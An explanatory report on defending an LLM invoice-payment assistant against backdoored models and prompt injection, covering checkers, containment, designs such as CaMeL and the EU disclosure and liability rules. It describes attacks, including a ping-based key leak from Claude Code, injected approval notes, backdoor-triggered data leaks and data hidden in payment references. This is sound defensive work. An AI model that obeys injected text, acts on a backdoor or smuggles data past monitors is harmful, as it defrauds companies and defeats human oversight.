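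Results against backdoors are better, but not good enough to rely on alone. Even CleanGen's token-by-token check let up to 3% of attacks succeed. If each fraudulent invoice has an independent 3% chance of success, a fraudster who submits 23 has about an even chance that at least one succeeds. A company may stop him in time if it investigates the first rejected payment, but it gives him more attempts if it just asks the assistant to try again. Retrying is harmless with a proof checker that works correctly, because it never accepts an invalid proof.

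A language model used as the checker is also open to prompt injection. If it is given the whole invoice, the fraudster can include a note saying that the finance director has already approved the new account. If it is related to the assistant, the two may share a backdoor. The company can reduce these risks by choosing an unrelated model and giving it only the extracted fields, but the checker then can't detect anything odd on the rest of the page.

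Developers also train safety rules into the main model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this worthwhile but doubt that such rules fail independently of the model, since both rely on the same understanding of the situation. They recommend external checks and would use a second AI mainly to reduce the number of bad actions that reach a simpler checker. In the invoice assistant, a language model could flag strange-looking invoices, while the account comparison determines whether any money is sent.

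## How far does restricting a model limit the damage?

A checker can stop a bad payment, but a defective invoice assistant could also leak invoices, delete records or edit the list of approved suppliers. Security engineers contain such risks by limiting what a component can reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* applies this idea, called containment, to backdoors. A hidden instruction to delete files has no effect if the model lacks permission to delete them.

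### Restrictions outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, recommends treating a model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The paper assumes nothing about how the model behaves and explicitly allows for backdoors in its weights. Two of its principles come from decades of work on ordinary software. Least privilege means each component gets only the permissions its task requires. Complete mediation means a separate program, the reference monitor, checks every action before it takes effect.

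The rules can't be in the model's prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that hostile text reaches the model in the same input as the rules and can override them. A backdoored model could also ignore them.

The monitor has to cover every route by which data can leave. The coding assistant Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the assistant read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computer can block all outgoing connections, including these lookups. It can't block them all with a hosted model, because it has to send every invoice to the host.

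The model should not have access to login credentials either. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* compares a model to an overconfident intern who may help plan a payment but must leave the transfer to a comptroller. In software, the comptroller is an ordinary program that adds the credentials after the model makes its request. A person should confirm any irreversible action with a button that works independently of the model.

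Logs and backups help after something has gone wrong, if the model can't alter them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that restoring a backup fails if the agent's login could also change the backups. Restoring can also bring the problem back if the backup includes an agent's stored memory that still contains the malicious instruction.

### A simulated model that always obeys the attacker

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measured how much such restrictions achieve. It simulated a fully compromised model that tries every attack in its repertoire, a reasonable stand-in for a backdoored model. The model had 13 tasks and 12 tools, including email, file deletion and the settings of industrial machines.

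Without any defence, the model carried out a severe action in every trial. Limiting it to a list of allowed tools reduced the rate to 62%. Simple checks on its requests to those tools didn't lower the rate further, because the attacker could disguise a request, for example by adding a second recipient to an email. Thorough checks reduced the rate to 8%, and limiting permissions to the current task reduced it to zero. The attacker still achieved something in 23% of trials, such as getting a false statement into a report the model was supposed to write. Stricter checks on the tools can't prevent this, because the model is allowed to write the report.

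The monitors were also tested with two real models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which were honest but read hostile text. The smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of trials and the larger in 84%. The strictest monitor let through 1% and 8%, respectively. Every attack that got through was a falsified report from the same task.

Human approval without a monitor failed completely in the simulation, because the model could keep submitting requests. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, the chance that at least one of *k* requests gets through is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 52% after seven requests and 90% after 22. Limiting the model to one request per task cut severe actions from 100% to 17%. The reviewer's accuracy and fatigue were assumptions, so these percentages don't predict how real clerks would perform. But the limit has little downside, so the company should adopt it.

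### Designs that separate instructions from data

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
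- **Plan-then-execute.** The model decides on its actions before it reads any outside data.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another step combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM.** One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools. The first refers to the second's answers by placeholders, and ordinary software fills in the values.
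- **Code-then-execute.** The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data.
- **Context minimisation.** The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so hostile words in the request can't influence the wording.

In one example, an agent finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounting department. With map-reduce, a malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice. It can't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

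Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their patterns with ten case studies rather than benchmark scores. The best-known implementation with measured results is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program.
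2. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it asks a second model, which has no tools.
3. The software that runs the program records where every value came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, it checks the values and their origins against a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with hidden attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests showed larger losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a different set of tasks, and 13.4 points for the two strongest. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The share of tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, partly because some models couldn't write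 a program that ran. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 16.7% to 0.14%.

CaMeL may also be more than some companies need. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), it allowed 2.5% of attacks and completed 27.5% of tasks, while a filter called PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. But PromptArmor offers no guarantee, and attackers can adapt to filters. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues automatically rewrote attacks after each failure and raised the success rate against another filter from zero to 28%. CaMeL also costs more to use. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a typical task needed 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output.

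Most task failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data, so the program couldn't add a step if a file turned out to need one. The invoice company largely avoids this problem because it processes every invoice in the same way. An engineer can write the program once, and then the assistant doesn't need a planning model.

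### When the planning model has a backdoor

These designs protect an uncompromised model from malicious data. Ma, Li and colleagues assume nobody has tampered with the model, and *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of threats to autonomous agents, excludes poisoned weights from its scope. Someone deploying a third-party model can't safely make that assumption. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues backdoored agents through their fine-tuning data or their base model. When triggered, the agents leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time.

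If CaMeL's planning model has a backdoor, the program it writes may include a payment to the fraudster, and the software will still follow that program exactly. The guarantee that outside text can't add an action still holds, and it has some value here because the planning model never reads an invoice, so the fraudster can't use one to deliver a trigger. The trigger would have to be in something the model does see, such as the date, a tool description or a phrase that clerks often use.

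A trigger on an invoice does reach the second model, which reads the text. That model can't use tools, but it can return the wrong amount or account number. Separating instructions from data doesn't guarantee that these values are right, even if the model has no backdoor. Deployers often use the same model for both roles, as Xu et al. and Peters-Gill et al. did in their tests, so a company should assume that a backdoor affects both.

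A policy can still work when the planning model is backdoored if a person wrote the policy, ordinary software enforces it, and it doesn't rely on that model. A policy that only blocks account numbers taken from untrusted text would fail, because the backdoored model can write a fraudster's number directly into its program. Checking the number against a list of approved accounts works wherever the number came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes this approach. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how the model reasons, but it doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

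Protection fails if the model writes its own restrictions. Xu and colleagues tested three designs in which the agent's model writes a policy, a plan of permitted steps or a list of constraints. Depending on the design, 11 to 14 of the 15 models wrote restrictions that let attacks through, even though the models were honest. A backdoored model could leave such a gap on purpose.

In their alternative, CapLite, ordinary software derives the rules from the tool descriptions. It allows a change only if the recipient, amount or other critical value appears in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. This rule would also restrict a backdoored model, although the model could still swap two recipients whom the user had named. CapLite completed only 28% of tasks, about half as many as an undefended agent. It would also work badly for the invoice company, because a clerk who writes "pay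 this invoice" states neither the amount nor the account, so CapLite would have to ask for both every time.

### Restricting the invoice assistant

Suppose the company has 400 suppliers that each send 25 invoices a month. At first, the assistant uses a clerk's login and has all of the clerk's permissions. The company then adds one restriction at a time, and each row of the table includes all the restrictions above it.

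| Restriction added | What a defective model could still do |
|---|---|
| None | Pay anyone any amount, edit the supplier list, and leak or delete anything the clerk can reach |
| Least privilege: the model reads one invoice at a time and can only propose a payment | Propose any payment, steal the bank login from its computer, and leak invoices |
| Separate credentials: another program, on another computer, holds the bank login | Propose any payment and leak invoices |
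| No outgoing connections | Propose any payment, and hide stolen data in the payment reference |
| Fixed fields: the model returns only a supplier number, an amount and a due date, and a program adds the account and reference | Pay the wrong approved supplier, or pay the wrong amount or on the wrong date |
| One payment per invoice, with a clerk's approval above $1,000 | Make the same errors, up to $1,000 per invoice |
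| A monthly limit of $5,000 per supplier on payments without approval | Make the same errors, up to $5,000 per supplier |
| A one-day delay, protected logs and random checks | Pay a plausible but wrong amount that nobody notices in time, or delay payments |

The fixed fields remove the largest risk, because the model no longer handles account numbers and can pay only accounts already on the list. NCC Group recommends not letting the model handle any value that an ordinary program can look up. The limit of one payment per invoice prevents a failure described in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), where the plan for a banking task contained one payment but the agent made two, first to the attacker and then for the bill.

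Without the monthly limit, a dishonest supplier whose trigger inflates every payment to just under $1,000 could collect almost $25,000 a month. The limit reduces this to $5,000. A model that overpaid all 400 suppliers could still cost the company up to $2 million in a month, but most of that money would go to honest suppliers, who would probably return it.

Random checks are more likely to catch a fraud the longer it continues. If clerks compare a random 10% of the small payments with the original invoices, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten false payments (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly invoices are below the approval limit, clerks must make 800 checks a month, which takes about 13 hours at one minute each. The one-day delay lets the company cancel a payment if a clerk finds the error in time.

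Even without a backdoor, a dishonest supplier could write a higher amount on the invoice. With the backdoor, the invoice stays correct, so a clerk has to compare it with the payment to find the fraud. A backdoor in the restricted assistant is therefore only slightly more useful to the supplier than ordinary invoice fraud, which the company already has to guard against. Where a purchase order exists, a program can prevent both by comparing the amounts.

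If a third party hosts the model, blocking all outgoing connections except the one to the host doesn't stop the host from copying invoices. The company can reduce what it reveals by removing details the model doesn't need, such as employees' names.

### Defects that spread through the output

Even an isolated model has to produce output, and the output can carry data or instructions past the restrictions. The amount of data depends on the format, so fixed fields limit leaks as well as wrong payments. A payment reference of 140 characters can hold a password. If the model can choose only the last two digits of an amount, each payment can carry one of 100 values (less than seven bits), or about one letter.

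Program code is much harder to restrict. A coding model may work on a locked-down computer, but the company later runs the model's code elsewhere, with access to real data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a compromised coding agent could get malicious software installed without downloading it. The agent adds a line that refers to the malicious package, and a programmer installs the package when the code fails to run. The company should therefore give the finished code as few permissions as it gave the model, and review that code as if a stranger had written it.

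Text can be dangerous when another model reads it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The first two agents treated an attacker's instruction in the database as data and did not follow it. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as instructions and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending data separately from instructions, and no attack in their main test succeeded afterwards.

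That fix works if the coordinator is trustworthy, but a backdoored coordinator can write the malicious instruction itself. The third agent therefore needs its own limits on whom it may email. Companies should also be careful when training a new model on an old one's answers, because the owl experiment showed that traits can pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless.

### Keeping a replacement ready

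Containment can stop a defective model from doing harm, but it can't make the model work correctly, so the company also needs a way to replace it. Replacing it is easier if the restrictions are in software separate from the model, because they stay in place when the model changes.

New versions should start with a small share of the work, an approach engineers call a staged release. Suppose a new version gets 6% of invoices wrong instead of 3%, and two weeks pass before suppliers complain. The company processes about 500 invoices per working day, or 5,000 in that time. The new version makes about 300 wrong payments if it handles all of them, but only about 15 if it handles 5%. However, a staged release delays the full release by two weeks, and the company has to run two versions in the meantime.

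The company can also run the new version on every invoice without acting on its answers, and compare them with the old version's. This puts no money at risk, but doubles the cost of running the model during the trial. If the versions make different mistakes, their answers will differ on up to 9% of invoices, or about 45 a day, which a clerk would have to examine. Neither method is likely to expose a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear during the trial.

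Staged release works only if the company decides when the version changes, which isn't always possible with a hosted model. As FINOS's *Instability in foundation model behaviour* points out, a company that relies entirely on the supplier's own tests is trusting the supplier with every change.

The company should keep the old model, its template, its software and its settings together so that it can go back to them. With a hosted model, it can go back only while the supplier still offers the old version. Going back doesn't recover any money, but if the company stores a version label with each payment, it can tell which payments to check.

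A second supplier protects the company if a model is withdrawn, as Fable 5 was, and lets it stop using a model on suspicion alone. The company has to adapt its instructions to the second model, run its regression tests on both, and let another firm see its invoices. It should also send the second model a few invoices every week, because a replacement that nobody uses may not work when it is needed. Alternatively, the company could run an open-weight model on its own computer. No supplier could switch that model off, but it may be less accurate and needs suitable hardware.

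The invoice company may not need either. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 13 of them working days. The company would receive about 6,500 invoices in that time. At one minute each, clerks could process them by hand in about 108 hours, or roughly three weeks of work for one person.

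## What must suppliers disclose, and who is liable?

The company can restrict and replace its model on its own. It could choose a better model if developers had to share what they know, and recover losses if someone else were liable for a defect. In the European Union, the AI Act covers disclosure and the new Product Liability Directive covers compensation.

### What a model's developer has to hand over

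Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, and its provider is the company that puts it on the market. A company that builds an invoice assistant on such a model normally counts as the provider of an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists what the model's provider must prepare.

| Document | Who is entitled to it | Required for open-source models? |
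|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build on the model | No |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | The Act names nobody | Yes |
| A summary of the training content | Everyone | Yes |

Customers therefore have no right to the test results that authorities can request. An annex to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, sets the minimum that customers must get, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy and release date, and the type and origin of its training data. The minimum doesn't include whether the provider has looked for backdoors. The provider can withhold trade secrets, but it must keep the information up to date. A provider that finds a backdoor after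 release should therefore arguably report it as a limitation, although the Act doesn't mention backdoors.

A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its weights are public and its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. A company that downloads a small open-weight model may therefore get only the training summary and whatever else the developer chooses to publish.

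The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office if the provider withholds information.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and the invoice company fine-tunes it in three passes over 5,000 invoices of 1,000 tokens each. The fine-tuning uses 15 million tokens, a millionth of the original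 number.

An attacker can also easily stay below the threshold, since poisoning an open-weight model can cost under $100. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that nobody may have to update the model's documentation after a fine-tune below the threshold, even though fine-tuning can change the model's biases and risks. The law firm infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, who may not know that the fine-tune exists. It notes an exception for a fine-tuner that markets the model under its own name.

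### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2027 for eight listed areas of use and to August 2028 for the remaining systems, mainly AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

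Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the invoice assistant is not high-risk. But under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The same happens if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

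The maker of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or component. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that without this agreement, the maker could not be sure of meeting its own obligations.

Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need such an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads an open-weight language model to rank job applicants would therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never contacted. Few developers will want to negotiate with everyone who downloads their weights. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, which would make standard agreements easier.

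### Who pays for an injury

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets new liability rules that treat software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a voice-controlled oven that uses another company's language model. A backdoor in the model turns the oven on at night and starts a fire in the kitchen. The owner can claim the full amount from either the oven's maker or the model's developer, and whichever pays can try to recover money from the other. Neither can avoid liability by blaming whoever poisoned the training data, or by excluding liability in the owner's contract. If the backdoor arrived in an update to a hosted model after the sale, the oven's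 maker is still liable, provided it had agreed to such updates.

The owner can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the oven was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect was likely. A lawsuit could therefore reveal more about a model than any customer can learn before buying it, although courts can keep trade secrets confidential.

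The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the oven's maker used a volunteer's quantised model, the maker, not the volunteer, would be liable for the model's defects. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers is less clearly exempt, because the directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) tentatively takes the same view of free tools on a company's website.

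### Defects that nobody could have found

A maker avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow the defect to be discovered. This defence covers fewer backdoors than it might seem to, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the maker knew. A maker that never ran a backdoor scanner will struggle to use the defence if a published scanner would have found the backdoor. The defence may also weaken if better scanners appear while the maker can still update the product.

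Cryptographic backdoors are harder to judge. The oven's maker could not find one by querying a hosted model, but the host could read its own code. The directive doesn't specify whose access counts, so courts will have to decide.

Whether the defence is available will also depend on the country. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

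### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and a correction to the text clarified that it covers products marketed after 8 December. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

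Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law too, on 8 October, and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't use the directive to sue a private company, because directives bind governments.

### Lost money

None of this would help the invoice company recover a payment to a fraudster, because the directive compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses.

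ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they will bear any losses themselves if they give an AI agent their login details. This is another reason to keep the bank login away from the model.

The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims by companies. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), published later the same month, reported that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back. For now, the company has to rely on its contracts and ordinary national law.

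### Government purchasing in the United States

The US government has used its role as a buyer to get information from AI suppliers. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to ask them for notice before they add new AI features. In December 2025 it told agencies that buy language models to ask for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, and a way for users to report bad answers. The December rules are meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, so the documents might not cover backdoors.

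A private company can't invoke these rules, but it can ask for the same documents, which the supplier can share with little effort once they exist. Voluntary commitments are weaker still. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models and would publish the models' capabilities and limitations. A customer can't normally enforce such a promise unless its own contract repeats it.

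### What a contract can add

The invoice company could ask a model's supplier for four things that the law doesn't clearly give it:

- Notice before any change to the weights, quantisation, system prompt, filters or default settings. A clause that mentions only "the model" might not cover changes like those that degraded Claude Code, which left the weights alone.
- A fixed version with a guaranteed lifetime, so that the company has time to test its replacement.
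- Audit rights, including permission to test which model answers its requests. Many suppliers forbid reverse engineering, and the contract should make clear that such tests are allowed.
- Prompt notice if the supplier discovers poisoned data, a backdoor or an intrusion.

Reed Smith advises that companies selling products to consumers should have contracts that give them the information they would need to defend a liability claim and specify who is responsible for security updates.

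Standard terms offer much less. Under their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic provided their services "as is" and, with some exceptions, limited liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the company pays one cent per invoice for 10,000 invoices a month, that limit is $1,200. Even with the restrictions described earlier, one dishonest supplier could collect up to $5,000 in a month. Common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, exclude warranties and liability as far as the law allows. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a company that spends $100 a month probably can't.

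### Why suppliers don't disclose more

Developers spend heavily on data and training methods that a competitor could copy from a good description. Copyright holders could use a detailed list of sources as evidence in a lawsuit, and attackers could use it to choose which websites to poison. Sometimes the developer doesn't know where its data came from, because it bought the data or collected it automatically.

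These are good reasons not to publish everything about training data, but they hardly justify silence about changes. A notice that default settings will change on a given date reveals little to a competitor. For more sensitive material, a supplier could show its records to an independent auditor who promises confidentiality, much as the AI Act reserves the fullest documentation for authorities rather than customers.

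### What the invoice company could find out

Suppose the company operates in the EU and asks everyone who contributed to its assistant about possible backdoors.

| Supplier | What the company can demand | Would the answer reveal a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a commercial hosted model | Capabilities, limitations, and the type and origin of the training data | Only if the developer knows of it and reports it |
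| Developer of a small open-source model | The public summary of training content | Almost certainly not |
| Seller of a fine-tune | Whatever the contract provides, and possibly the information due from a model provider | Perhaps, if the seller shares the training examples |
| Volunteer who quantised the model | Nothing | No |
| Reseller or host | Whatever the contract provides | No, but it may reveal a change of model |

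A supplier may fail to disclose a backdoor because it doesn't know about it or because it is dishonest. Even full access to the training data would not be enough for a company that doesn't know what to look for. Souly and colleagues trained their largest poisoned model on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at about 1,000 tokens each. They poisoned 250 of those documents, roughly one in a million. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to read about three million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and might not recognise it.

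Searching training data for a known trigger is much easier than searching for an unknown one, so the company should ask the developer to keep the data, search it whenever researchers report a new attack, and tell customers what it finds.
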